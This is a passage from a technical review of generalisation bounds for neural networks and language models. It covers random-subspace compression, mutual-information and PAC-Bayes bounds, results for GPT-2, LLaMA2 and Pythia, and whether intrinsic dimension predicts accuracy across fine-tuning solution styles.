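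where $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples on which the lead is at most $\gamma$. (Since two scores can each move by $\gamma$ in opposite directions, a lead of $2\gamma$ is the safe requirement, but this changes only a constant.)

A network trained in a random subspace fits this scheme without any loss. Its $d$ coordinates are the parameters, and the random seed and the starting or pretrained weights form the helper string. The compressed classifier is then identical to the trained one, so $\gamma$ is zero. Aghajanyan and colleagues also assume that each coordinate has a fixed precision, such as 32 bits, which makes $\ln r$ a constant. This gives

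$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right).$$

The ambient dimension has dropped out, so a larger pretrained model with a smaller $d$ gets a stronger guarantee.

The hidden constant matters in practice. For 750 coordinates and 50,000 examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.12. The finite-list bound multiplies this by about 3.3 at 32 bits per coordinate and by about 1.2 at 4 bits, which gives the earlier values of 0.41 and 0.14. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, with 207 coordinates and 3,700 examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.24, but the complexity term at 32 bits is 0.79, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between the task's two possible answers.

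Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula applies only to models trained in the subspace, and that nobody has shown that ordinary training stays in such a subspace. They restate Arora and colleagues' theorem with the original classifier $f$ on the left-hand side instead of the compressed classifier $g$. This substitution is harmless when $f$ and $g$ are identical, but the general theorem does not support it.

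### Mutual information

File length can overstate how much a model has learned from its training data. An algorithm that always returns the same network, whatever the data, cannot overfit, even if that network takes a gigabyte to store. Mutual information avoids this problem. Written $I(W; S)$, it measures how much the trained weights $W$ reveal about the training set $S$, and it is zero for an algorithm that ignores the data. As Nadjahi and colleagues recount, Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that the average generalisation gap in error rate is at most

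$$\sqrt{\frac{I(W; S)}{2n}}.$$

The mutual information bound has the same form as the Occam bound, but it limits the average gap between training and test error over many possible training sets, not the gap for a particular one. For weights of limited precision, Yang and colleagues note that mutual information is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most the average file length. Using mutual information instead of a bit count therefore never makes the bound looser.

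The mutual information between $W$ and the training set is difficult to measure, because each sample of $W$ takes a full training run and the number of samples needed grows quickly with the dimension of $W$. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore apply the bound to training in random subspaces. For each fixed subspace, they compute the bound from the mutual information between the $d$ coordinates and the training set, then average it over subspaces. The averaged bound is never looser than the original bound applied to all $D$ parameters, and it requires measuring mutual information for only $d$ coordinates, which is far fewer than $D$.

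Real-valued coordinates are a problem here too, because if training is deterministic, the endless digits of $w$ can reveal so much about the training set that the mutual information is infinite. Nadjahi and colleagues propose either rounding the coordinates or measuring how much $w$ reveals about one training example at a time. The second quantity can stay finite because the other examples obscure each one's contribution.

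They illustrate the second solution with a problem they can solve exactly, estimating the mean of a $D$-dimensional normal distribution from $n$ examples when the estimate must lie in a random $d$-dimensional subspace. The coordinates of the estimate contain $\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$ nats of information about each example, which is proportional to $d$. The true gap between test and training squared error is $2d/n$. For $D = 15$, $d = 5$ and $n = 100$, their bound is about 1.23, while the true gap is 0.1. The bound also shrinks more slowly than the gap as $n$ grows.

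In the experiments on image-classifying networks, the coordinates are rounded and the mutual information is replaced with Lotfi and colleagues' formula for the file length. The information-theoretic bound therefore uses the same bit count as the compression bound.

### Guarantees for the original network

Most of these guarantees cover a model that differs from an ordinarily trained network. Lotfi and colleagues' bound covers the rounded network in the random subspace, a PAC-Bayes bound covers a network drawn at random from $Q$, and Arora and colleagues state that their theorem covers the compressed classifier, not the original. To extend a guarantee from the compressed network to the original, we have to show that the two networks behave similarly on new data, not just on the training examples.

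Nadjahi and colleagues do this for weights that lie close to a random subspace but not exactly in it. They assume the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and their guarantee includes a penalty proportional to the distance between the weights and their projection onto the subspace. This penalty would be very large for ordinary training, because projecting a vector onto 750 random directions out of 199,210 typically leaves 99.8% of its length outside the subspace. They therefore add a term to the training loss that pulls the weights towards the subspace, so their guarantee still applies to a modified form of training.

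*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) combines projection and rounding with a different measure of information, the conditional mutual information (CMI). It is defined for $n$ pairs of examples, where a coin toss decides which example in each pair is used for training. The CMI is how much someone who can see all the pairs learns about the coin tosses from the trained model. It is always finite, because $n$ tosses contain only $n$ bits. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$.

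A finite CMI bound can still be too large to be useful. Earlier researchers constructed learning problems where the number of parameters grows very quickly with $n$ and the CMI bound does not shrink as data accumulate. Sefidgaran and colleagues project the trained model onto $d$ random directions and round the result. They then bound the original model's generalisation gap by the CMI bound for this compressed model plus $\epsilon$, the average difference between the two models' gaps. On the constructed problems, the new bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This works because $\epsilon$ compares only the gaps, so the two models can make different predictions. But each application still requires a proof that $\epsilon$ is small, and the constructed problems are convex, unlike neural network training.

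*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) fills the gap for Arora and colleagues' method. Its proof requires a randomised compression procedure that, for any single input, almost always preserves the network's output. Since the random choices do not depend on the training examples, the procedure is as reliable on new inputs as on the training examples, and the guarantee carries over to the original network. Arora and colleagues' procedure compresses each layer separately, using random matrices as the helper string. It relies on the later layers of a trained network to dampen small random errors from earlier ones. Projecting a finished network onto a single small random subspace is much cruder, because it discards almost everything that training changed.

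Bazinet and colleagues measure the difference between the two models instead of proving that it is small. If $f$ is the original network and $h$ the compressed one, $f$ can be wrong only where $h$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr(f \text{ and } h \text{ disagree}).$$

Checking for disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. If $f$ and $h$ disagree on 100 of 10,000 new inputs, the true rate of disagreement is below about 1.3% with 99% confidence, and we add this to the bound for $h$ to get a bound for $f$. The method works for any $f$, including networks trained in the ordinary way, because the guarantee uses only the short description of $h$ and the observed agreement. $f$ doesn't need a short description.

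## How tight are the guarantees in practice?

On easy image tasks, guarantees based on random subspaces limit the error rate to far below that of random guessing, but they still allow several times as many errors as ordinary networks make. On harder tasks, they are barely better than guessing. Guarantees for language models have improved quickly since 2024, mostly because of more training examples and better ways of compressing a whole network. Most of these guarantees no longer use a random subspace.

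### Image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for image classifiers with the method described in the previous section. They tried many subspace dimensions and kept the one with the best bound. All the bounds in the table are limits on the error rate that hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Best earlier bound | Subspace bound | Subspace bound after pretraining | Ordinary network, held-out test |
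|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The last column shows how loose the bounds are. It gives an upper limit, calculated from held-out images, on the error of a network trained in the ordinary way. Actual test errors are slightly lower. In experiments described earlier, ordinary training reached an error of about 0.8% on MNIST and 14% on CIFAR-10.

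These results depend on the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning, which deletes small weights, and kept the rest of the procedure, the MNIST file grew from 0.4 to 6.5 kilobytes and the bound rose from 11.6% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10 the file grew from 1.2 to 57.8 kilobytes and the bound became vacuous. Much like $d_{90}$, the best subspace dimension rose with the difficulty of the task, from 1,000 for MNIST to 2,500 for FashionMNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

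By the square-root formula, with 50,000 examples, a 1.2-kilobyte file accounts for about 26 percentage points of the 58.2% bound for CIFAR-10. The other 32 or so are training error, so the compressed network must get roughly a third of its training images wrong, while an ordinary network can fit all of them.

Pretraining on ImageNet lowers the CIFAR-10 bound by 23 points. The file shrinks only from 1.2 to 1.0 kilobytes, which accounts for about 2 of those points, so most of the gain must come from a better fit to the training images. Some of the gain may be due to the architecture, because Lotfi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch but fine-tuned a larger one, EfficientNet-B0.

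The bounds also show that the networks find real structure in the data. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take up 20.3 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues compress them to as little as 8.6 kilobytes, including both the model and the corrections needed to recover every label from its predictions. Random labels almost certainly could not be compressed this much.

### Changing the data and the network

Lotfi and colleagues argue that their bounds are tight enough to explain several facts about generalisation. If so, changes to the data or the network that worsen generalisation should also worsen the bounds. The team tested several such changes.

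The first test compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, each with about 500,000 parameters. The convolutional network had the better bound because it fitted the images as well with a shorter description. Shuffling the pixels reversed the order, because the convolutional network became much harder to compress while the fully connected network was unaffected. The intrinsic dimensions that Li and colleagues measured on MNIST follow the same pattern.

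With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every subspace dimension. Small subspaces could not fit the labels, and the networks from large subspaces took more storage than the labels. This had to happen because random labels cannot be compressed into a short file.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared two networks of almost the same size, about 1.45 million parameters. One was ordinary, and the other had built-in rotation symmetry, so it processed an image in the same way when the image was turned by a multiple of 45 degrees. On 12,000 rotated digits, the symmetric network was easier to compress and had a better bound. The advantage disappeared on upright digits, which do not share the symmetry.

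They also examined whether the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is necessary for good generalisation, as many researchers have suggested. They compared SGD with full-batch training, which computes each step from all the training examples.

| Task and network | Bound with SGD | Best bound with full-batch training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.55% | 11.20% |
| MNIST after pretraining on house numbers, LeNet-5 | 9.0% | 8.7% |
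| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the randomness may help but is not needed to explain why networks generalise. The first three rows support this, because the differences are about the size of the 0.5-point variation they found between repeated runs. The last row shows a clearer advantage for SGD.

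In all these comparisons, a smaller bound does not prove a smaller error. Two networks with bounds of 58% and 61% could have true errors of 30% and 20%, respectively. The tests with shuffled pixels and rotated digits are persuasive mainly because the order of the bounds matches what researchers already know about the networks' test errors.

Under select conditions, with the subspace dimension fixed at 35,000, the bounds also reproduced double descent as the networks got wider.

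### Bounds that train on part of the data first

Using some of the training data to choose the prior can give much tighter bounds. The experimenter splits the data in two, trains a network on the first part and centres the prior on that network. Models close to it then have short descriptions. The bound is valid because it uses only the second part of the data, which was not used to choose the prior.

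Lotfi and colleagues used this method to obtain the figures in the last column of the first table, including 1.4% for MNIST and 16.6% for CIFAR-10. They searched over subspace dimensions and found that $d = 0$ was best on every dataset, which means training on the first part of the data, changing nothing afterwards, and using the second part as a test set.

The bound then contains almost no information about why the network generalises. For CIFAR-10, the first part was 80% of the data, which leaves 10,000 images for the test. For any network, however complex, the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the error rate on 10,000 fresh images, with 95% confidence. We can conclude that the network works, but we learn nothing about its complexity, because all the learning took place before the bound applies.

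Lotfi and colleagues found that this simple test matched or beat the data-dependent bounds in earlier papers. They argue that those bounds therefore explain no more about generalisation than the low validation error of the networks behind their priors does. A bound whose prior does not depend on the training data is looser, but it covers all of training.

Bounds for pretrained networks lie between these extremes. The 35.1% bound for CIFAR-10 accounts for everything the network learned from that dataset, but not for what it learned from ImageNet.

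### The first guarantees for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct token using its predictions. The bounds above apply only to losses that stay within a fixed range, but this loss has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

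Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this problem by mixing in a small amount of random guessing. If the model's own probability for a token is $p$ and there are $V$ possible tokens, the new probability is

$$(1 - \alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $\alpha = 0.1$ limits the loss on any token to at most 18.9 bits. A larger $\alpha$ lowers this maximum but makes the predictions worse, so $\alpha$ is chosen to give the best bound.

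To make the description short enough, they combined a random subspace with LoRA in a method called SubLoRA:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \text{LoRA}(Pw).$$

A fixed random matrix $P$ turns the $d$ trainable numbers $w$ into the entries of LoRA's thin matrices. Unlike in ordinary LoRA, $\theta_0$ is random, so the model learns language only by training $w$. The table shows the results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on more than 9 billion tokens of web text.

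| Method | Bound, bits per token | Validation loss, bits per token | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random subspace alone | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | – | 99.99% |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for pretraining large language models, and the best results required the random subspace. The SubLoRA bound is fairly tight for the model it covers, at 1.6 bits above the validation loss. But that model is 6.2 bits worse than an ordinary GPT-2, and its text is often ungrammatical.

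Even so, the bound depends on word order as well as word choice. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, all the bounds got worse, and the one on next-token error became vacuous.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

The SubLoRA bounds treat each document as a single example, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. This wastes data, since a document can contain thousands of tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to count every token as a data point.

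The proof considers the tokens one at a time. Given the text so far, the next token is a random draw, and the model's loss on it can differ from the expected loss. These differences average to zero whatever came before, so they tend to cancel over a long text even though the tokens are not independent. Azuma's inequality bounds how far their average is likely to be from zero. The complexity term keeps its square-root form, but the number of tokens replaces the number of documents.

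With billions of examples, a much longer description is affordable. Lotfi and colleagues compared several ways of shortening the description of the same GPT-2 architecture:

| Method | Bound, bits per token | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA, improved | 10.44 | 89.4% |
| LoRA without a subspace | 7.85 | 78.2% |
| Kronecker products with a subspace | 10.02 | 88.8% |
| Kronecker products without a subspace | 8.03 | 80.8% |
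| Monarch matrices without a subspace | 7.65 | 75.9% |
| Ordinary GPT-2, rounded after training | 7.61 | 74.8% |

Kronecker products and Monarch matrices build a large weight matrix out of smaller ones. In both direct comparisons, removing the random subspace improved the bound by about 2 to 2.6 bits. The subspace makes the file shorter, but with so many examples, the shorter file improves the bound less than the lost accuracy worsens it. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that subspace compression is "no longer necessary or even beneficial" here.

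The last row has the best bound. It needs no special training, only rounding the weights of a trained GPT-2, so the guarantee covers a model that writes good text. The same approach gives non-vacuous bounds for published LLaMA2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the smallest model, with about two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the bounds are 4.28 bits per token and a next-token error of 47.5%.

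Lotfi and colleagues tested whether such bounds reflect more than simple word statistics by comparing GPT-2 with a Markov chain, which predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training text. They also trained versions of GPT-2 that could see only a few previous tokens.

| Previous tokens visible | GPT-2 bound, bits per token | Markov chain bound, bits per token |
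|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The Markov chain's bound gets worse beyond one token of context because its table of counts becomes too large. GPT-2 can use longer contexts without a longer description. No Markov chain comes close to GPT-2's bound of 7.6, so word frequencies and common pairs cannot account for it. The original SubLoRA bound of 12.12 is less impressive, because word frequencies alone achieve 11.3 here, though the two bounds use different ways of counting.

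The token-level bounds cover only the expected loss if we redraw each next token while keeping the preceding text from the training data. A model in use faces new preceding text, so the bounds do not apply there.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually plausible, particularly at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot do well just by remembering the one it saw. They estimated the redrawn loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to generate the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. But larger GPT-2 models do better on almost any measure, so a high correlation across a few sizes is weak evidence that the bound covers what matters.

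### Larger models

Larger networks usually generalise better, but many of these bounds get worse as networks grow. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they found the best bound when the network had only slightly more parameters than there were training images. Larger networks could be compressed by a greater factor, but their compressed files were still slowly growing in size.

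The SubLoRA bounds showed signs of the opposite trend. They were 11.95 to 12.10 bits per token for four GPT-2 models with 354 to 849 million parameters, and 12.12 for the model with 124 million. These differences are small, and the bounds on next-token error show no clear trend. But Lotfi and colleagues tuned the larger models less, so better bounds may be possible for them.

The bound again gets looser as models grow if they are compressed by rounding their weights instead of by training in a subspace, because the compressed file then grows in proportion to the number of weights. For LLaMA2, the bound rises from 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion parameters to 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion. The largest model fits the text best, but it has ten times as many weights as the smallest. At the same precision, this makes its complexity term about 3.2 times as large, because the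 term grows with the square root of the file size.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that developers do not normally increase the size of a model while keeping the data fixed. The best use of a given amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the dataset grows with the model. For $D$ parameters, $T$ tokens and $b$ bits per parameter, they define the complexity per token as approximately

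$$C = \frac{D}{T}\, b \ln 2,$$

which stays constant as the model grows. They then prove that

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{rounding loss},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the rounding loss is the increase in training loss caused by storing the weights at low precision. The expected loss again refers to redrawn tokens after training text. The main improvement over Azuma's inequality is that the largest term is proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$, which is larger when $C$ is small.

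With 4 bits per parameter, $C$ is about 0.14, so $C \ln V$ is about 1.5 nats per token (one nat is 1.44 bits) and $\sqrt{2C}$ is about 0.5. The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound for Pythia, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The bound improved with model size because the training loss, the variation $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss all fell. The two largest penalty terms did not shrink. The results omit the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding it did not work properly.

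This method does not use a random subspace, so every parameter counts towards the model's complexity. The guarantee depends on having 20 tokens per parameter, so it explains why larger models need not overfit if the dataset grows with them, but not why they can do better on the same data.

### A description that does not depend on the parameter count

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the information it receives during training rather than by counting its parameters. A "teacher" model learns from real text, while a "student" model learns only from text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates many numbered batches of text and the teacher selects one for it to train on. The list of selected numbers serves as the student's description, because anyone who also knows the student's starting point and random seed can generate the same batches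 and repeat the training without the teacher or the real text.

The selection rule makes the chosen text follow the teacher's distribution $Q$ instead of the student's distribution $P$. On average, this takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ bits, plus a small overhead for each batch. Suppose the student gives two words equal probability and the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Encoding the teacher's choice then takes about 0.53 bits on average. If the teacher also gives them equal probability, the choice needs almost no bits, whereas recording which word came up would take a full bit. Apart from the overhead, the description therefore grows only when the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's.

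Generating all these candidates would take far too long, but a bound requires only the length of the list. Qiu and colleagues calculate this length by drawing text directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. For compute-optimal language models, the result is close to one bit per parameter, and it falls as models grow. At one bit per parameter, the largest penalty in Finzi and colleagues' formula would be less than 0.4 nats, compared with 1.5 at four bits.

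The resulting bounds are the best so far for compute-optimal language models. They are lower than the bounds from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding loses no accuracy. They also improve with model size when every model trains on the same 2 billion tokens. At the same performance, larger models have shorter descriptions because they learn more from each example. This answers the objection about model size for both text and generated images.

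The method also predicts overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the model's description grew faster than the loss fell, so the best bound came after about one pass through the data.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher trained on real text, and calculating it requires training both models. The description also includes information that the student later loses, so it may be longer than necessary. But the result shows that a network can have a short description even when no small subspace is known to contain its weights.

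### Fine-tuning brings the subspace back

Random subspaces are still useful when examples are scarce. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each area has about 440,000 to 2.5 million training questions, far fewer than the billions of tokens in pretraining.

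The method first trains a teacher with reinforcement learning, using ordinary LoRA at rank 64. It then trains a student to match the teacher's predictions on text the student generates. The student uses TinyLoRA, which allows changes only within a small fixed subspace. Finally, the method rounds the student's trainable parameters to five levels, or about 2.3 bits each. The bound depends only on the final file, so the teacher can have any number of trainable parameters.

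A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds randomness beyond the choice of questions. In the proof, all the random numbers for generating an answer are therefore drawn in advance. Given a question and these numbers, each possible model produces exactly one answer, so the usual argument applies. In the experiments, sampling 64 answers per question made the additional uncertainty negligible.

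The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points higher than the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points lower than the student's. The penalty for complexity was 7 to 8 points in three of the four areas. With about 450,000 questions, a penalty of that size corresponds to a file of roughly a kilobyte.

The small subspace is necessary for these results. Even at rank 1, ordinary LoRA gave only vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model. Training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average.

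These guarantees explain only what fine-tuning adds. They also would not strictly hold if Qwen3.5's pretraining text included the training questions, many of which come from public collections.

### Does the complexity term explain anything?

A tight bound can still give the wrong explanation of why a network generalises. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that many proposed measures of generalisation are fragile, meaning that small changes to training can change the measure a lot while hardly changing test error. One example is the path norm, which adds up the strength of all the routes through a network. For a residual network trained on FashionMNIST, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to between 100,000 and 1,000,000.

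Their criticism of the subspace bounds is different. They computed Lotfi and colleagues' bound for growing training sets from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the subspace dimension fixed. For CIFAR-10 they used 3,500 dimensions and then 10,000. They report two problems:

- The compressed network's training error was large. It rose with the number of training examples and stayed close to the test error, so much of the bound's accuracy came from this term.
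- The description length, measured by the KL divergence, stayed almost flat as the number of examples grew, on both datasets.

Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound mainly measures the quality of the compression, and that its complexity term does not reflect how much there is to learn from more data.

The first point is correct for CIFAR-10, where the training error accounts for more than half of the 58.2%. But we should also expect high training error, close to the test error, from a network with little capacity to memorise. A larger training set is harder to fit within 3,500 dimensions, so the training error rises towards the test error as the set grows. The main weakness is that the result describes a network with about 32% training error, while the puzzle of generalisation concerns networks that fit their training data perfectly.

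The second point follows largely from the design of the experiment. With the dimension fixed at 3,500 and each coordinate rounded to one of seven levels, the coordinates take at most about 9,800 bits, however many training examples there are. The penalty in the bound still falls as examples are added, because the formula divides the description length by the number of examples. For 9,800 bits, the penalty is about 82 percentage points with 5,000 examples and 26 with 50,000.

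Lotfi and colleagues' procedure lets the dimension vary, and the best value rises from 1,000 for MNIST to 10,000 for CIFAR-100. A fairer test would choose the dimension again for each training set. Zhang and Louis's result still shows that the description length at a *fixed* dimension is a poor indicator of how much data the network has learned from.

As an alternative, they recommend a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. They tested it on a two-class version of MNIST with 10,000 images. For a fully connected network with a test error of about 3%, the bound was 14.2%. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way did not change the bound. For a convolutional residual network, the shuffling raised the test error from about 2% to about 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

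Shuffling the pixels therefore affects this bound much as it affects the subspace bound, even though this bound does not involve compressing a trained network. The shuffling experiments alone cannot show whether compressibility is the right explanation. This bound has its own weakness, since it relies on an approximation that does not account for the training algorithm or the features a network learns.

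### Networks that generalise without a short description

The bounds show that a network with a short description and low training error will generalise, but not that every network that generalises has a short description, and Lotfi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In the SubLoRA experiments, the ordinary GPT-2 has by far the lowest validation loss in the comparison, 4.35, even though its bound of 70.76 bits per token is vacuous.

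A poor bound can mean that the network is complex, or only that nobody has found a good way to compress it. For the same GPT-2 architecture, the bound fell from 12.12 to 7.61 bits when researchers counted tokens instead of documents and stopped using the subspace, although the networks had not become simpler.

A network can also generalise well even if it contains a lot of incompressible information. Suppose we take an accurate image classifier and add a component that stores a million random digits and never affects the output. Its predictions and test error stay the same, but an exact description of its weights becomes much longer. Compression methods can discard such information only if they can identify it. The same is true of harmless memorisation, for example when a network stores the labels of a few unusual training images without changing its predictions elsewhere.

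Even a tight bound does not explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues use the shape of the training curve and the eigenvalues of the Hessian to explain why larger models are easier to compress, but they acknowledge that they have no explanation for either.

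## Does a lower measured dimension predict better generalisation?

A lower measured dimension predicts better generalisation in some comparisons. When researchers train one language model on differently written solutions to the same problems, the styles that take fewer parameters to fit usually lead to higher accuracy on new problems. When they compare different networks on the same task, the pattern is less consistent and can reverse depending on the threshold chosen.

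Good generalisation can mean high test accuracy or a small gap between training and test accuracy. A model can have one without the other. For example, random guessing has almost no gap but low test accuracy. Guarantees based on short descriptions of the network limit the gap, but most of the experiments below report test accuracy.

### Versions of one pretrained model

Aghajanyan and colleagues looked for a correlation in the RoBERTa-Base model whose $d_{90}$ they had tracked during pretraining. They plotted accuracy on held-out examples against $d_{90}$ for the saved versions of the model on six datasets. Versions with a lower $d_{90}$ were more accurate. They also plotted the relative generalisation gap,

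$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{eval}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{eval}}},$$

which is the gap as a share of the error rate on held-out examples. It is 0.5 for a model with 95% training accuracy and 90% held-out accuracy, but 0.2 for one with 80% and 75%, although both gaps are 5 points. The relative gap was also smaller where $d_{90}$ was lower. Aghajanyan and colleagues call both correlations strong but give no coefficients.

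The relative threshold does not explain the correlation with accuracy, since it sets a stricter target for better versions.

Pretraining is a more serious problem, because it both lowers $d_{90}$ and improves accuracy. Any quantity that falls during pretraining would show a similar correlation, even the number of pretraining steps remaining, which doesn't explain generalisation. Differences between the datasets could also contribute to the correlation with the generalisation gap, since easier tasks had a lower $d_{90}$ throughout. A better test would compare models with the same amount of pretraining but different $d_{90}$.

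### Fourteen ways of writing out a solution

Prasad and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the pretrained model fixed and changing the training data. They made 14 training sets from GSM8K word problems, each with solutions in a different style. Larger models wrote most of the solutions, and the team discarded those with wrong final answers. This left 6,200 to 7,500 examples per style, and the number of examples did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

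They fine-tuned two Gemma-3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on each set, and tried different LoRA sizes to find the smallest update that reached a training accuracy threshold. Each model had one threshold for all sets. To set it, they trained the model at full capacity for one pass through each set and took 90% of the highest training accuracy that any style reached. The threshold was 63.0% for the 4B model and 24.3% for the 1B model.

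The table shows the results for the 4B model. Overall accuracy is the geometric mean of the accuracies on the GSM8K test set and five variants of it, which include problems with irrelevant sentences or harder arithmetic.

| Style of solution | Parameters needed (millions) | GSM8K test accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, executed by a computer | 1.49 | 62.8% | 46.2% |
| Program, simulated by the model | 1.49 | 64.8% | 38.9% |
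| Explanation with frequent checking | 2.05 | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| Unrestricted explanation | 2.05 | 67.5% | 42.0% |
| Plan, then solution | 2.05 | 64.8% | 38.2% |
| Long explanation by a stronger model | 2.55 | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| One or two sentences | 3.92 | 59.0% | 32.6% |
| Critical-thinking template | 104 | 63.8% | 37.5% |
| One or two sentences, 2 irrelevant steps | 533 | 50.1% | 26.3% |
| Equations only | 533 | 44.6% | 22.1% |
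| One or two sentences, 8 irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 23.0% | 11.7% |
| One or two sentences, 4 irrelevant steps | 2,730 | 41.3% | 21.4% |
| Answer only, with filler text | 2,730 | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| Answer only | 5,246 | 14.9% | 7.2% |

The largest value, 5,246 million, exceeds the model's nominal 4 billion parameters because the LoRA count includes redundant parameters. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries, but full-rank LoRA changes it through the product of two matrices of that size, which together have two million entries, half of them redundant. The value means the model needed LoRA at full capacity to reach the threshold with bare answers.

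Prasad and colleagues ranked the styles by overall accuracy and compared that ranking with the rankings given by intrinsic dimension and three simpler measures. Token perplexity measures how improbable the average token of a solution is under the model before fine-tuning, and the KL divergence adds up this improbability over the whole solution. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure orders the styles exactly as expected from their accuracy, and 0 means no relationship.

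| Measure | Rank correlation, 4B model | Rank correlation, 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Token perplexity | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Length of solution | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| KL divergence | −0.17 | −0.18 |

The correlation is weaker for the 1B model, so predictions of accuracy based on dimension can be far off. For example, four styles needed the same 31.45 million parameters, but their overall accuracies ranged from 2.9% to 9.7%.

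A test on other tasks supports the measure. Prasad and colleagues trained the 4B model with four of the styles on two groups of puzzles. The first group had algorithmic puzzles, such as converting numbers between bases, and the second had puzzles such as continuing number sequences and tracking a rotating cube. Intrinsic dimension ranked the four styles perfectly by accuracy in both groups. In the second group, bare answers gave the highest accuracy and needed the fewest parameters (0.4 million), so a low dimension does not simply reflect the presence of written reasoning. Token perplexity ranked the styles in exactly the reverse order in that group. With four styles, a perfect ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck in each group.

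They also replaced half the solutions in two training sets with ones that led to wrong answers. For explanations of one or two sentences, the dimension rose from 3.92 to 2,730 million and overall accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.6%. For unrestricted explanations, the dimension rose from 2.05 to 257 million and accuracy fell from 42.0% to 29.2%. This resembles the experiment with shuffled labels.

### Does the common threshold build accuracy into the measure?

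To some extent it does, although the threshold uses only training accuracy. The 4B model trained for six to eight passes through the data, so it could memorise many answers if the update was large enough. With bare answers, it solves only about 15% of new problems, so to reach the threshold of 63% on the training problems it probably has to memorise about half the answers. With a style that gives 67% accuracy on new problems, it can reach the threshold without memorising any.

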